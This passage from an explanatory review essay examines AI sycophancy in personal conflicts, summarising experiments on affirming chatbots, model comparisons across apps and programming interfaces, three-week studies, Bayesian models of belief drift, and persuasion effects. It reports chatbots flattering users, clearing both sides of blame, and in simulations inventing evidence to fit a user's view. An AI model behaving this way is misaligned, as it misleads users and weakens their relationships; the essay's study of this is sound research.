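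| | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varied style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varied label | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

All six differences were statistically significant. Participants who had read an affirming reply were also less likely to apologise or admit fault in their messages to the other person (50%, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply). Writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although nobody was going to receive these messages.

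People who imagined a conflict knew only what they had read about it. Like the Cologne students who read about Michael, they had no stake and no firm view, so they had good reason to treat the reply as informative. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew far more about what had happened. But the experiments also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't show that knowing more protects people.

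The first experiment also varied the style of the replies, making half warm and chatty, as if from a close friend, and half impersonal. Style made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. For Ruth, this suggests that an assistant's friendly tone matters less than whether it approves of what she did. The experiment did not separately test the effect of accepting a person's feelings, which is different from using a friendly tone.

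### The label and the appearance of objectivity

In the second experiment, some participants were told that a reply came from a person, and others that the same reply came from an AI system. Participants rated the supposed human's reply 0.64 points better and trusted the human's integrity 1.09 points more. They were also more willing to return to the human for advice. But the label did not detectably change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, and affirmation had a similar effect under either label.

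This result fits poorly with the idea that a listener's influence depends on trust. In Cologne, students' recall followed their descriptions closely only if they trusted Armin's judgement. Here, people trusted the supposed human more but were not influenced more. Trust may matter more for memory than for judgement. Or it may matter only up to a point, and people trusted both sources enough to take the reply seriously. The experiment could also have missed a modest difference, because detecting a change in the size of an effect takes more participants than detecting the effect itself.

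The more objective participants rated the adviser, the more affirmation increased how right they felt (a coefficient of 0.72) and reduced their willingness to make amends (−0.52). This could matter a great deal for chatbots. Ruth may discount Tom's support because she knows he is her friend, but an assistant has no obvious reason to favor her over Colin.

However, the researchers measured perceived objectivity but did not manipulate it. Participants rated the adviser after reading the reply, and being convinced by the reply may have led them to rate the adviser as objective. To test whether perceived objectivity matters, researchers would have to show everyone the same reply, telling some participants that it came from a neutral mediator and others that it came from their best friend. The comparison between human and AI labels was a rough version of this test, and it found no difference.

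People also don't seem to notice when a chatbot takes their side. In the live-chat experiment, 7% of those who talked to the affirming model spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who talked to the disapproving model. Both models had instructions to reach a fixed verdict whatever the participant told them.

Warning people that a model is sycophantic may not help much either. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites research on such warnings. They changed what people thought of the model but did not reliably reduce its effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends.

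### Eight turns about a real conflict

The third experiment is the closest to a conversation Ruth might have. Cheng and colleagues looked for people who had been through something very similar to one of four situations, which involved a relationship boundary, interfering in somebody else's business, leaving somebody out, and making somebody uncomfortable. In one example, a person upsets their partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. Of the 1,713 people recruited, 881 did not qualify and another 32 failed an attention check.

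The remaining 800 briefly described their conflict and then discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot, GPT-4o. They could ask questions, argue or demand a verdict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, before it received any details of the conflict, to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

Participants who had talked to the affirming model rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than the other participants rated themselves (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). Their willingness to repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower (0.22 to 0.75). Judging from the width of these intervals, the differences were about 0.6 and 0.25 standard deviations. Participants also rated the affirming model's replies as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

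In all four situations, the participant was the person who might have upset somebody. The researchers chose ambiguous cases because people's views of them can shift more easily in either direction. The result therefore applies better to Ruth's feelings about calling Colin a parasite than to her feelings about his unpaid half of the bill. People who believe they are the victim may start out more certain that they are right, which leaves an affirming assistant less room to raise their confidence.

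Besides being less approving, the disapproving model mentioned the other person's point of view far more often than the affirming model, which did so in fewer than 10% of its replies. Participants who used the disapproving model may have felt less in the right because of the condemnation or because of the reminders of the other person's point of view. Some of Nils and Rimé's listeners offered both sympathy and a new perspective, and a chatbot could do the same.

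Ordinary chatbots seem to behave more like the affirming model. When Cheng and colleagues gave the participants' conversations to the unmodified GPT-4o and to GPT-5, both endorsed the users' actions about as often as the affirming model had.

### No test of memory and no later test

After the chat, participants wrote down their impressions of the model, rated themselves and the model, and answered questions about their personality and background. None of these tasks tested their memory of the conflict. McGregor and Holmes found that blame can shift before recall becomes biased, so the ratings don't show whether participants also remembered the conflict differently.

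Participants described the conflict before talking to the chatbot, and the experiment could have provided some evidence if they had also been asked to describe it afterwards. The researchers could then have checked whether people who had talked to the affirming model now left out more of what counted against them. Without a record of the conflict, the researchers still could not have said which description was accurate.

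The effects might also have disappeared by the next morning. Cheng and colleagues took all their ratings in the same session and then explained that they had assigned the chatbot's opinion in advance. That explanation was fair to the participants, but after hearing it, they could not have shown in a later survey how long the effect normally lasts. To measure that, researchers would have to delay the explanation until after the last test.

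The live chat also mixed the effect of the chatbot's replies with the effect of telling a one-sided story, which can change judgement by itself. The imagined conflicts are better evidence about the effect of the replies, because those participants only read replies.

### A neutral chatbot and 1,099 people

Ibrahim and colleagues found no such effect on judgement when they compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one. They had noticed that people who used an affirming assistant for three weeks became less satisfied with their social lives, and wondered whether the assistant had turned them against the people they discussed. They tested this in a separate preregistered study with 1,099 participants. After a single conversation about a conflict, participants who had used the affirming model blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral model, and were no less inclined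 to take that person's perspective.

Their paper summarises this study in a footnote, which leaves the details to a supplement and does not give the size of the differences or their margins of error. The study was large enough that, if the researchers divided participants into two equal groups, they had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. The difference in how right people felt in Cheng and colleagues' live chat was more than three times that size.

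The two results can both be true, because the studies compared the affirming model with different things. Cheng and colleagues compared it with a model that told people they were wrong, so the gap they found includes both the difference between affirmation and neutrality and the difference between neutrality and disapproval. Ibrahim and colleagues compared affirmation only with neutrality and found no difference. If their result also applies to feeling in the right, most of the gap in the live chat came from disapproval making people less sure they were right.

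After the live chat, people rated how right they had been at about 5.2 out of 7 if the model had affirmed them and about 4.2 if it had disapproved. Nobody gave a rating before the chat, and no group went without one, so their starting point is unknown. The one-point difference could have come from the affirming model raising their confidence, the disapproving model lowering it, or some of both.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, explaining that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. This is plausible because an assistant that answers a question without objecting to anything in it seems to accept the user's account. If Ruth asks how to make Colin pay and the assistant lists three ways to do it, she may conclude that it agrees he should.

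That suggests another way to reconcile the studies. Perhaps Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral model also made people feel supported, moving both groups in the same direction. They tried to avoid this by having GPT-4o write a reply without instructions to take a side, then removing any validating language in a second step. But removing that language does not add the other person's point of view. A group that discussed the conflict with nobody would help distinguish the two explanations. That group should resemble both of the others if affirmation has no effect, but should blame the other person less than either if neutral replies work as approval.

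The studies also asked different questions. Cheng and colleagues asked people to judge their own behaviour, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked how much they blamed the other person. Ruth could decide that she had nothing to apologise for without blaming Colin any more than before. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 391 people, participants said the affirming assistant gave them more confidence and clarity about what to do next than the neutral one did (a difference of 0.39 standard deviations). Affirmation may therefore make people more willing to act on a view without changing it.

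The choice of comparison also affects findings about trust. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted affirming models more than disapproving ones. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had about 1,000 people rate five kinds of reply to written conflicts: critical, neutral, mildly supportive, sycophantic and fawning. Trust was highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell once the assistant plainly took the user's side, a peak that an experiment with only two kinds of reply could not have found.

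Until one experiment combines these conditions, the safest reading is that people are more convinced they were right after a chatbot agrees with them than after it tells them they were wrong. It is uncertain whether the agreement makes them more convinced than they already were. The difference still matters in practice. In the imagined conflicts, the forum had blamed the author, so the disapproving reply was arguably more accurate, and people who received the affirming reply missed a useful correction.

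### Strangers or friends as the standard

In the *Science* letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that affirming replies caused the changes in people's intentions, but questions how Cheng and colleagues chose the human advice they used as a baseline. The main objection, quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), is that highly rated comments and expert answers may not resemble ordinary social life, where people also flatter each other. Meng adds that a less sycophantic assistant might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

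In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues defend their choice to compare the models with uninvolved people. They argue that no single human standard fits, because people use AI systems as advisers, editors, assistants and neutral outsiders, sometimes all at once. They chose uninvolved people because many users expect an outside opinion from a chatbot. A second comparison, with judgements from paid online workers, gave similar results. The researchers concede that friends might affirm people more or less often than strangers do, and that nobody has settled which.

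This gap is important for Ruth because her alternative to a chatbot is Tom, not a panel of strangers on Reddit. Tom has reasons to agree with her, since he likes her and wants to keep her friendship, but he may also have to live with the consequences if she falls out with Colin. The figures for the 11 models show that chatbots are more agreeable than strangers, but they could still be less agreeable than Tom.

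Meng's worry about empathy is easier to answer with existing evidence. In their reply, quoted by Simanaitis, Cheng and colleagues point to the experiment that varied warmth separately from approval. The warm style did not cause the change in judgement, so developers could in principle reduce unwarranted approval and keep the friendly tone. Yu and Rau's results suggest users might not mind. Their participants found mildly supportive replies warmer than sycophantic ones in most kinds of conflict, although in personal relationship conflicts the most sycophantic replies also seemed warm.

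### How affirming newer models are

The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested are now old, and later measurements vary with the method. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, November 2026) reported tests of four newer systems, using the same conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole in both the public chat apps and the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. The same model may answer differently in an app because apps add their own instructions and features.

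The researchers looked for four behaviours: reassuring the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's description of the situation, and telling both people in a conflict that they were not at fault when each gives their own side. The table gives the share of results that showed these behaviours, with all four combined.

| | Chat app | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
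| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Three of the four were more sycophantic in the app, so studies that use programming interfaces probably underestimate the sycophancy most people encounter. These percentages are not comparable with the 51% for the older models because they include gentle wording and sympathy as well as verdicts. Klem and Peters note that some of that may be ordinary politeness.

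Klem and Peters ran a more revealing test using both sides of 1,000 conflicts. Each conflict had a post by the person the forum had cleared and a version rewritten from the side of the person at fault. Random guessing would clear both people about a quarter of the time. DeepSeek cleared both in 82.3% of conflicts through its programming interface and in 43.0% in its app. If Ruth and Colin each described their quarrel to such a model, it would often tell both of them that they had done nothing wrong. ChatGPT showed the opposite pattern, clearing both people more often in its app than through its programming interface, by 24.2 percentage points.

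A chatbot may fail to tell users they were wrong even when it can judge the conflict well. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent assessments of conflicts with their replies to users. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a model had assessed the user's actions as wrong, its reply often left this out.

Yu and Rau had ten models from 2026 respond to 20 real conflicts, then had the same models rate all the replies for excessive validation. GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 scored highest, with averages above 4.3 out of 7, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest. Replies about personal conflicts were more validating than replies about conflicts at work. Claude also scored lowest of the four models in Klem and Peters's results for programming interfaces, but in the apps it scored higher than Gemini and DeepSeek,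 so a ranking from one setting may not hold in another.

Measured rates of sycophancy are lower in real conversations than in the tests. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations where people asked for guidance on relationships, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations. One reason is that users argued back in 21% of the relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% across subjects. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user argued back and in 9% of the others. Someone like Ruth, who wants to hear that she was right, may therefore get Claude to agree by insisting. These figures don't contradict the higher rates in the tests, because they come from Anthropic's own automated grader and most of these users had probably not done anything that a forum would condemn.

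Training can reduce the problem. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented conversations about relationships and reports that it was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, although other changes to the model may have contributed. Anthropic also reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more of its replies were too discouraging or moralising.

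Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried a different method on small open models. The model lists the other people affected by a conflict, predicts which replies each of them would reject, and is trained to prefer replies that all of them could accept. After this training, the models sided with 34.1% of users whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, down from 75.0%. The share of conflicts in which they cleared both people of blame fell from 62.9% to 26.6%.

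None of these studies tested the flagship models released in the second half of 2026. Developers have learned to make some models less affirming, but the results for apps and programming interfaces show that two versions of the same model can differ by tens of percentage points in how affirming they are. A current figure for the assistant Ruth uses would require testing that assistant in its own app.

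## Three weeks of conversations with an affirming assistant

The experiments on real conflicts each ended after one conversation, but people who confide in an assistant often go back to it. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks in early 2026. They randomly assigned each person to an affirming assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or no assistant.

People with an assistant had 12 conversations, four a week, each lasting 7 to 20 turns. They chose a topic for each conversation from a list of 16. Most topics were situations in which a person was considering or had done something unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help somebody or neglecting sleep, because the researchers wanted topics where uncritical approval could do harm. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone. About 84% of these participants completed all 12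 conversations, and dropout did not differ detectably between the assistants.

### What changed and what did not

The table compares the affirming group with the neutral group, in standard deviations.

| | Affirming compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the assistant for advice, relative to friends and family | 0.19 higher |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.20 lower |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference (−0.03) |
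| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference (−0.08) |
| Intellectual humility (readiness to accept that one may be wrong) | No detectable difference (0.01) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No detectable difference (0.06) |

People in the affirming group were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to friends and family. Ratings of the conversations suggest that this had more to do with feeling understood than with becoming more certain. Feeling understood was also the only session rating that rose over the three weeks. It rose in both groups, but started higher and rose faster in the affirming group, even though the assistants kept no record of earlier conversations.

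Satisfaction with real-life social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the affirming group and 5.70 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to participants comparing the people in their lives with the assistant. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the assistant, compared with 0.13 points in the affirming group. This smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

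The difference in social satisfaction is small. The researchers measured satisfaction during the three weeks, but participants without an assistant completed only the first and last surveys, so it is unclear whether the affirming assistant made people less satisfied or the neutral one made them more satisfied.

In a separate experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an affirming or neutral assistant and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. After the affirming conversation, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (0.26). If Ruth felt the same way, she might not tell Tom about the quarrel, and would miss anything he might have said in Colin's defence.

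Many people would still choose the affirming assistant. When 500 people tried all three kinds of assistant without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one. This group was more likely than the other participants to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Certainty stayed flat

After each conversation, participants also rated how certain they were of their own perspective. Those with the affirming assistant were more certain than those with the challenging one, but not detectably more so than those with the neutral one. Their certainty stayed level or fell slightly over the three weeks. This agrees with the same researchers' 1,099-person study, in which a single affirming conversation did not increase blame.

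People did not grow steadily surer of themselves over twelve affirming conversations, but they probably talked about many different things. Someone who talks about a friendship on Monday and about sleep on Wednesday has no reason to feel surer on Wednesday. The three-week study did not test what happens when someone like Ruth returns to the unpaid bill night after night, or when the assistant remembers her earlier complaints and can refer back to them.

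In *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations with 770 Italian adults, each participant discussed one topic, such as climate change or anxiety about mathematics, in every session over four weeks. The three-week study lacked this repetition. However, the assistants in *Talk2AI* were trying to persuade people, so the dataset does not show how returning to the same topic with an agreeable assistant affects them.

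The three-week study also did not test what participants remembered about the situations they discussed. Its results concern judgement, feelings and preferences.

### Why agreement could build up

A simple calculation shows why one might expect certainty to grow. Suppose Ruth is 60% sure she was in the right. She assumes the assistant agrees with people 80% of the time when they are right and 40% of the time when they are wrong.

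Out of 100 people in Ruth's position, 60 would be right and 40 wrong. The assistant would agree with 48 of the 60 and 16 of the 40. Of the 64 people it agreed with, 48 would be right, so its agreement should raise Ruth's confidence to 75%. If she counts each further agreement as fresh evidence, the same calculation gives 86% after the second and 92% after the third.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief using evidence. Ruth has applied it correctly, but her assumption about the assistant is wrong. If it agrees with everybody, it would agree with all 100 people, 60 of whom are right, so her confidence should stay at 60% however often she asks. If it agreed with 95% of people who were right and 90% of people who were wrong, its agreement should raise her confidence by only about one percentage point.

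She also has little reason to count the second agreement as new evidence. Even if the assistant is honest, she learns little more from asking it twice about the same one-sided account than from asking once.

An honest assistant would sometimes disagree, and under Ruth's original assumptions one disagreement should cut her confidence from 60% to 33%. Across many users, these drops balance the increases that follow agreement, but an assistant that never disagrees produces only the increases.

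Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, develop a related argument about evidence. In their model, a person has some initial data, d₀, and forms a belief about which hypothesis, h, explains it. She tells a chatbot her current hypothesis, h\*, and receives a new example, d₁. She then updates her belief in the usual way:

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

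A hypothesis gains support if it made the new example likely. An unbiased chatbot draws its examples from the world as it is, so over many rounds the person approaches the truth, provided the true explanation is among those she considers. A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from the world as it would be if her hypothesis, h\*, were true, so each example seems to confirm h\* even though the chatbot chose it because of that hypothesis.

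Batista and Griffiths prove that such examples do not move people towards the truth on average. The person expects each possible example with a probability of Σ p(d₁ | h\*) p(h\* | d₀), summed over the hypotheses she might hold. The sycophantic chatbot produces examples with exactly the same probabilities, because it draws them from whichever hypothesis she states. The two terms cancel, and the average belief after the conversation equals the average belief before it:

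E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Individuals still become more certain. Suppose 100 people each start out 60% sure of one explanation and 40% sure of another, and state one or the other in those proportions. After enough rounds, about 60 will be almost certain of the first and about 40 of the second, whichever is true. The effect is likely to be worse in a quarrel, because people who complain about a flatmate seldom argue the flatmate's case, so an agreeable assistant would push most of them toward their own side.

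### A guessing game with numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument by giving 557 people a version of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three were even, though many people guess that the numbers go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another set of numbers that fitted the rule.

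| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about which examples to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

If someone guessed "goes up by two", the chatbot that fitted its examples to the guess might show 8, 10, 12, while the one that contradicted the guess might show 2, 8, 14. Participants who saw fitting examples became more confident, although over 90% of them never found the rule. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect.

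The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. The difference in discovery between fitting and contradictory examples could be due to chance (p = 0.14). People who saw random numbers also left before giving a final rating more often (16.1%) than people whose examples fitted their guess (1.8%).

Batista and Griffiths interpret the ordinary chatbot's behaviour as sycophancy, but it may just have chosen obvious examples. Asked for more numbers like 2, 4, 6, it could easily produce 8, 10, 12 whatever the participant believed. In another group, the chatbot praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about which numbers to show. There, 11.8% found the rule, so praise did not obviously lead to worse results than the chatbot's ordinary behaviour.

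The game also differs from a quarrel because the chatbot knew the rule and could supply new examples. Ruth's assistant has no further evidence of what Colin did to offer her, though it can suggest more reasons to interpret his behaviour unfavourably.

### Simulated users and real chat logs

Three rounds are too few to show how far a belief might drift. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations of 100 rounds. The simulated user starts undecided between a true and a false claim. In each round she voices an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of favouring the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing it if necessary.

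The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened more often even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, and in half the conversations when all of them were.

Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the risk but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. An assistant could do this to Ruth by mentioning Colin's promise, her two reminders and the heater, but never the drawer. Telling the simulated user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced the risk without removing it.

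These simulations involved no people, so they show what could happen under certain assumptions, not how often it does. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking, such as believing that they had made a chatbot sentient. A statistical model in which the chatbot and the user influenced each other fitted the messages much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot.

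In that model, users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbots, and the chatbots had a weaker but longer-lasting influence on users. The largest accumulated influence was that of a chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep endorsing it. Ibrahim and colleagues cleared the chat history between sessions, which prevented any such effect from carrying over.

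These logs came mostly from members of a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, so the logs cannot show how common such spirals are. The order of messages also cannot prove that the chatbots caused the delusions. Mehta and colleagues say the experiment needed to prove it would be unethical.

The mathematical models predict that certainty will grow, but the three-week study found no increase. This could be because the study's topics changed and its conversation histories were cleared, whereas both models describe repeated exchanges about one question. Participants may also have noticed that the affirming assistant approved of everything, which is a good reason to give its approval little weight. They did rate it as more validating than the other assistants. In the calculation about Ruth, giving approval little weight would mean replacing 80% and 40% with two nearly equal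 figures.

### Affirming chatbots and political attitudes

Experiments on politics do show an increase in certainty. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Depending on their group, it affirmed their view of gun control, challenged it, discussed it without special instructions, or talked about cats and dogs. Participants rated their attitude and certainty before and after the conversation.

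Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that affirming conversations made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. Challenging conversations made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

Unlike the live chats about personal conflicts, these experiments included a group who talked about pets, which gives a rough baseline for how sure people are without discussing the subject. The increase in certainty therefore cannot be due only to a challenging chatbot making the comparison group less sure.

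To separate the effects of agreement and evidence, the third experiment had some affirming and challenging chatbots cite facts, while others only validated or disagreed. Affirming chatbots left people with more extreme attitudes than challenging ones when both cited facts, but there was no detectable difference when neither did. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If this holds for quarrels, telling Ruth she was right may affect her judgement less than giving her four reasons why Colin was wrong.

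Rathje and colleagues also found that affirming chatbots led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The three-week study found no such difference between its affirming and neutral groups. The boost may be brief, or a neutral assistant may produce some of it too.

Agreement does not always make political views more extreme. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. Whether the chatbot agreed made no detectable difference to how strongly people held their position, but it did change how they felt about the two parties. For example, people felt warmer towards the other party after one of its supposed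 members had agreed with them.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the most direct challenge to fears about sycophancy. In the study, 1,500 people made ten decisions each, drawn from 30 kinds, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without talking to a chatbot.

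The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than they did with no conversation. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than no conversation did. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

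Conlon and Schwardmann think that the useful information in the replies outweighed the flattery. The ordinary chatbot made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. It also made them more confident in their decisions, including those with no correct answer. Someone who is more confident after talking to an assistant therefore hasn't necessarily moved further in the direction they already favoured.

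This should only partly reassure Ruth. An assistant could tell her how flatmates usually divide bills, but it has less independent information to correct her account with than it would have in most of these tasks. She also has more reason to defend her first answer than someone deciding what to give a stranger.

### Two weeks after a moral argument

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating four of the acts, they spent five minutes discussing each with a chatbot that argued for a more lenient view if they had been strict, or a stricter one if they had been lenient. After the other four, they chatted about neutral subjects. They rated the acts again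 straight away, and 47 of them did so once more 14 to 16 days later.

| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Judgements shifted in the direction the chatbot had argued for, and the shift remained two weeks later. The later ratings did not differ significantly from those given straight after the conversation, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over that time. Ratings of how much punishment the person deserved changed less consistently.

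The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, which weakens the design because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people repeat them. Ratings in the neutral condition started near the middle, so they had less room to drift. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled out this drift as the explanation, but having the chatbot push people in a randomly chosen direction would have been a stronger test.

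The study is still relevant to Ruth's case because the participants were judging how badly somebody had behaved. It shows that a five-minute conversation can change such a judgement for two weeks. But the chatbot did the opposite of what an agreeable listener does, so the study doesn't show that agreement can have the same effect.

### How quickly other changes fade

Larger studies of persuasion have found that much of the change disappears. The table gives the share of the immediate effect that remained when researchers contacted people again.

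| | Time since the conversation | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | 1 week | 21% |
| Political opinions in the UK | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Attitudes after persuasion by AI | 5 to 10 months | 15% |
| Attitudes after persuasion by a person | 5 to 10 months | About 5%, too little to detect |

The figure for warmth comes from *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), in which Democrats spent five minutes discussing with a chatbot how Republicans think about environmental policy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), GPT-4o tried to persuade people in the UK of a particular political opinion. The last two rows come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which followed up 2,782 people. The AI's effect on their attitudes fell from 12.9 percentage points at first to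 1.9 at the follow-up, and human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4.

Changes in belief about conspiracy theories have lasted longer. In experiments published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, and the reduction had not faded two months later.

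*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested what makes a chatbot persuasive by changing one feature of the conversation at a time, with 2,193 participants. The chatbot remained about as persuasive when participants knew it was meant to change their minds, when its replies were half as long, and when it sent one message instead of holding a conversation. It became much less persuasive only when it was forbidden to use facts and arguments. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that affirming chatbots made attitudes more extreme when they supplied facts.

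Chatbots can also strengthen a false belief. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), chatbots instructed to mislead people increased their belief in conspiracy theories. When participants immediately read a correction of the chatbot's false claims, they typically believed the theory less than they had at the start. That result may not apply to Ruth, because her assistant would be supporting a view of Colin that she already held, and nobody can readily send her a correction.

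*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such conversations affect what people believe about later events. People who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 talked to a chatbot that argued against those theories within days of the attack. Their belief fell by about seven points out of 100 in both experiments.

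The evidence is mixed on whether changing a person's belief about one event also changes their beliefs about new events. Two months after the Trump conversations, participants were less likely than the comparison groups to think that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. About a month after the Kirk conversations, there was no detectable effect on beliefs about a newer attack on a church, though general belief in conspiracy theories was slightly lower (by 3.3 points, p = 0.04).

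Nearly all these chatbots were meant to change people's minds, so the results show only that a conversation with an AI system can have lasting effects. Kim and colleagues came closer to testing agreement, since some of their chatbots took the participant's side. They questioned 1,627 people again at least four weeks later, and most of the differences between the groups had disappeared. The conversations had not shifted people's own positions, so the follow-up could not test whether such a shift would last.

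A change produced by agreement could fade sooner than one produced by argument, because agreement adds less information. It could also last longer, because a person who already holds a view keeps repeating it after the conversation ends. In McGregor and Holmes's study, participants who played lawyers still leaned towards their own client 40 weeks after telling a one-sided story, even though nobody had agreed with them.

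## What follows for AI assistants, and how to measure it

Suppose Ruth complains about Colin to an AI assistant, which takes her side. No experiment described so far has tested what someone in her position would remember about the conflict weeks later. Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues studied conversations like hers but did not test memory, and Chan and colleagues tested memory only for a film. The older experiments with human listeners and unanswered letters suggest conflicting predictions about what Ruth would remember.

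### Three predictions

If shared reality matters most, Ruth's memory will shift only if she trusts the assistant and feels that it sees the quarrel as she does. In a Cologne study, students' recall followed the listener's opinion when they believed he had recognised the person they described, but not when they believed he had failed to. An affirming assistant should therefore bias Ruth's memory more than a neutral one, and an unanswered complaint should have little effect.

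If retelling matters most, an unanswered complaint should change memory as much as a conversation does. Tversky and Marsh's students remembered more of a roommate's annoying acts after writing a letter of complaint, although nobody replied. Ruth's memory would depend on which facts she included in her account. An assistant could still affect it by drawing out more complaints about Colin, but agreeing with her would have no additional effect.

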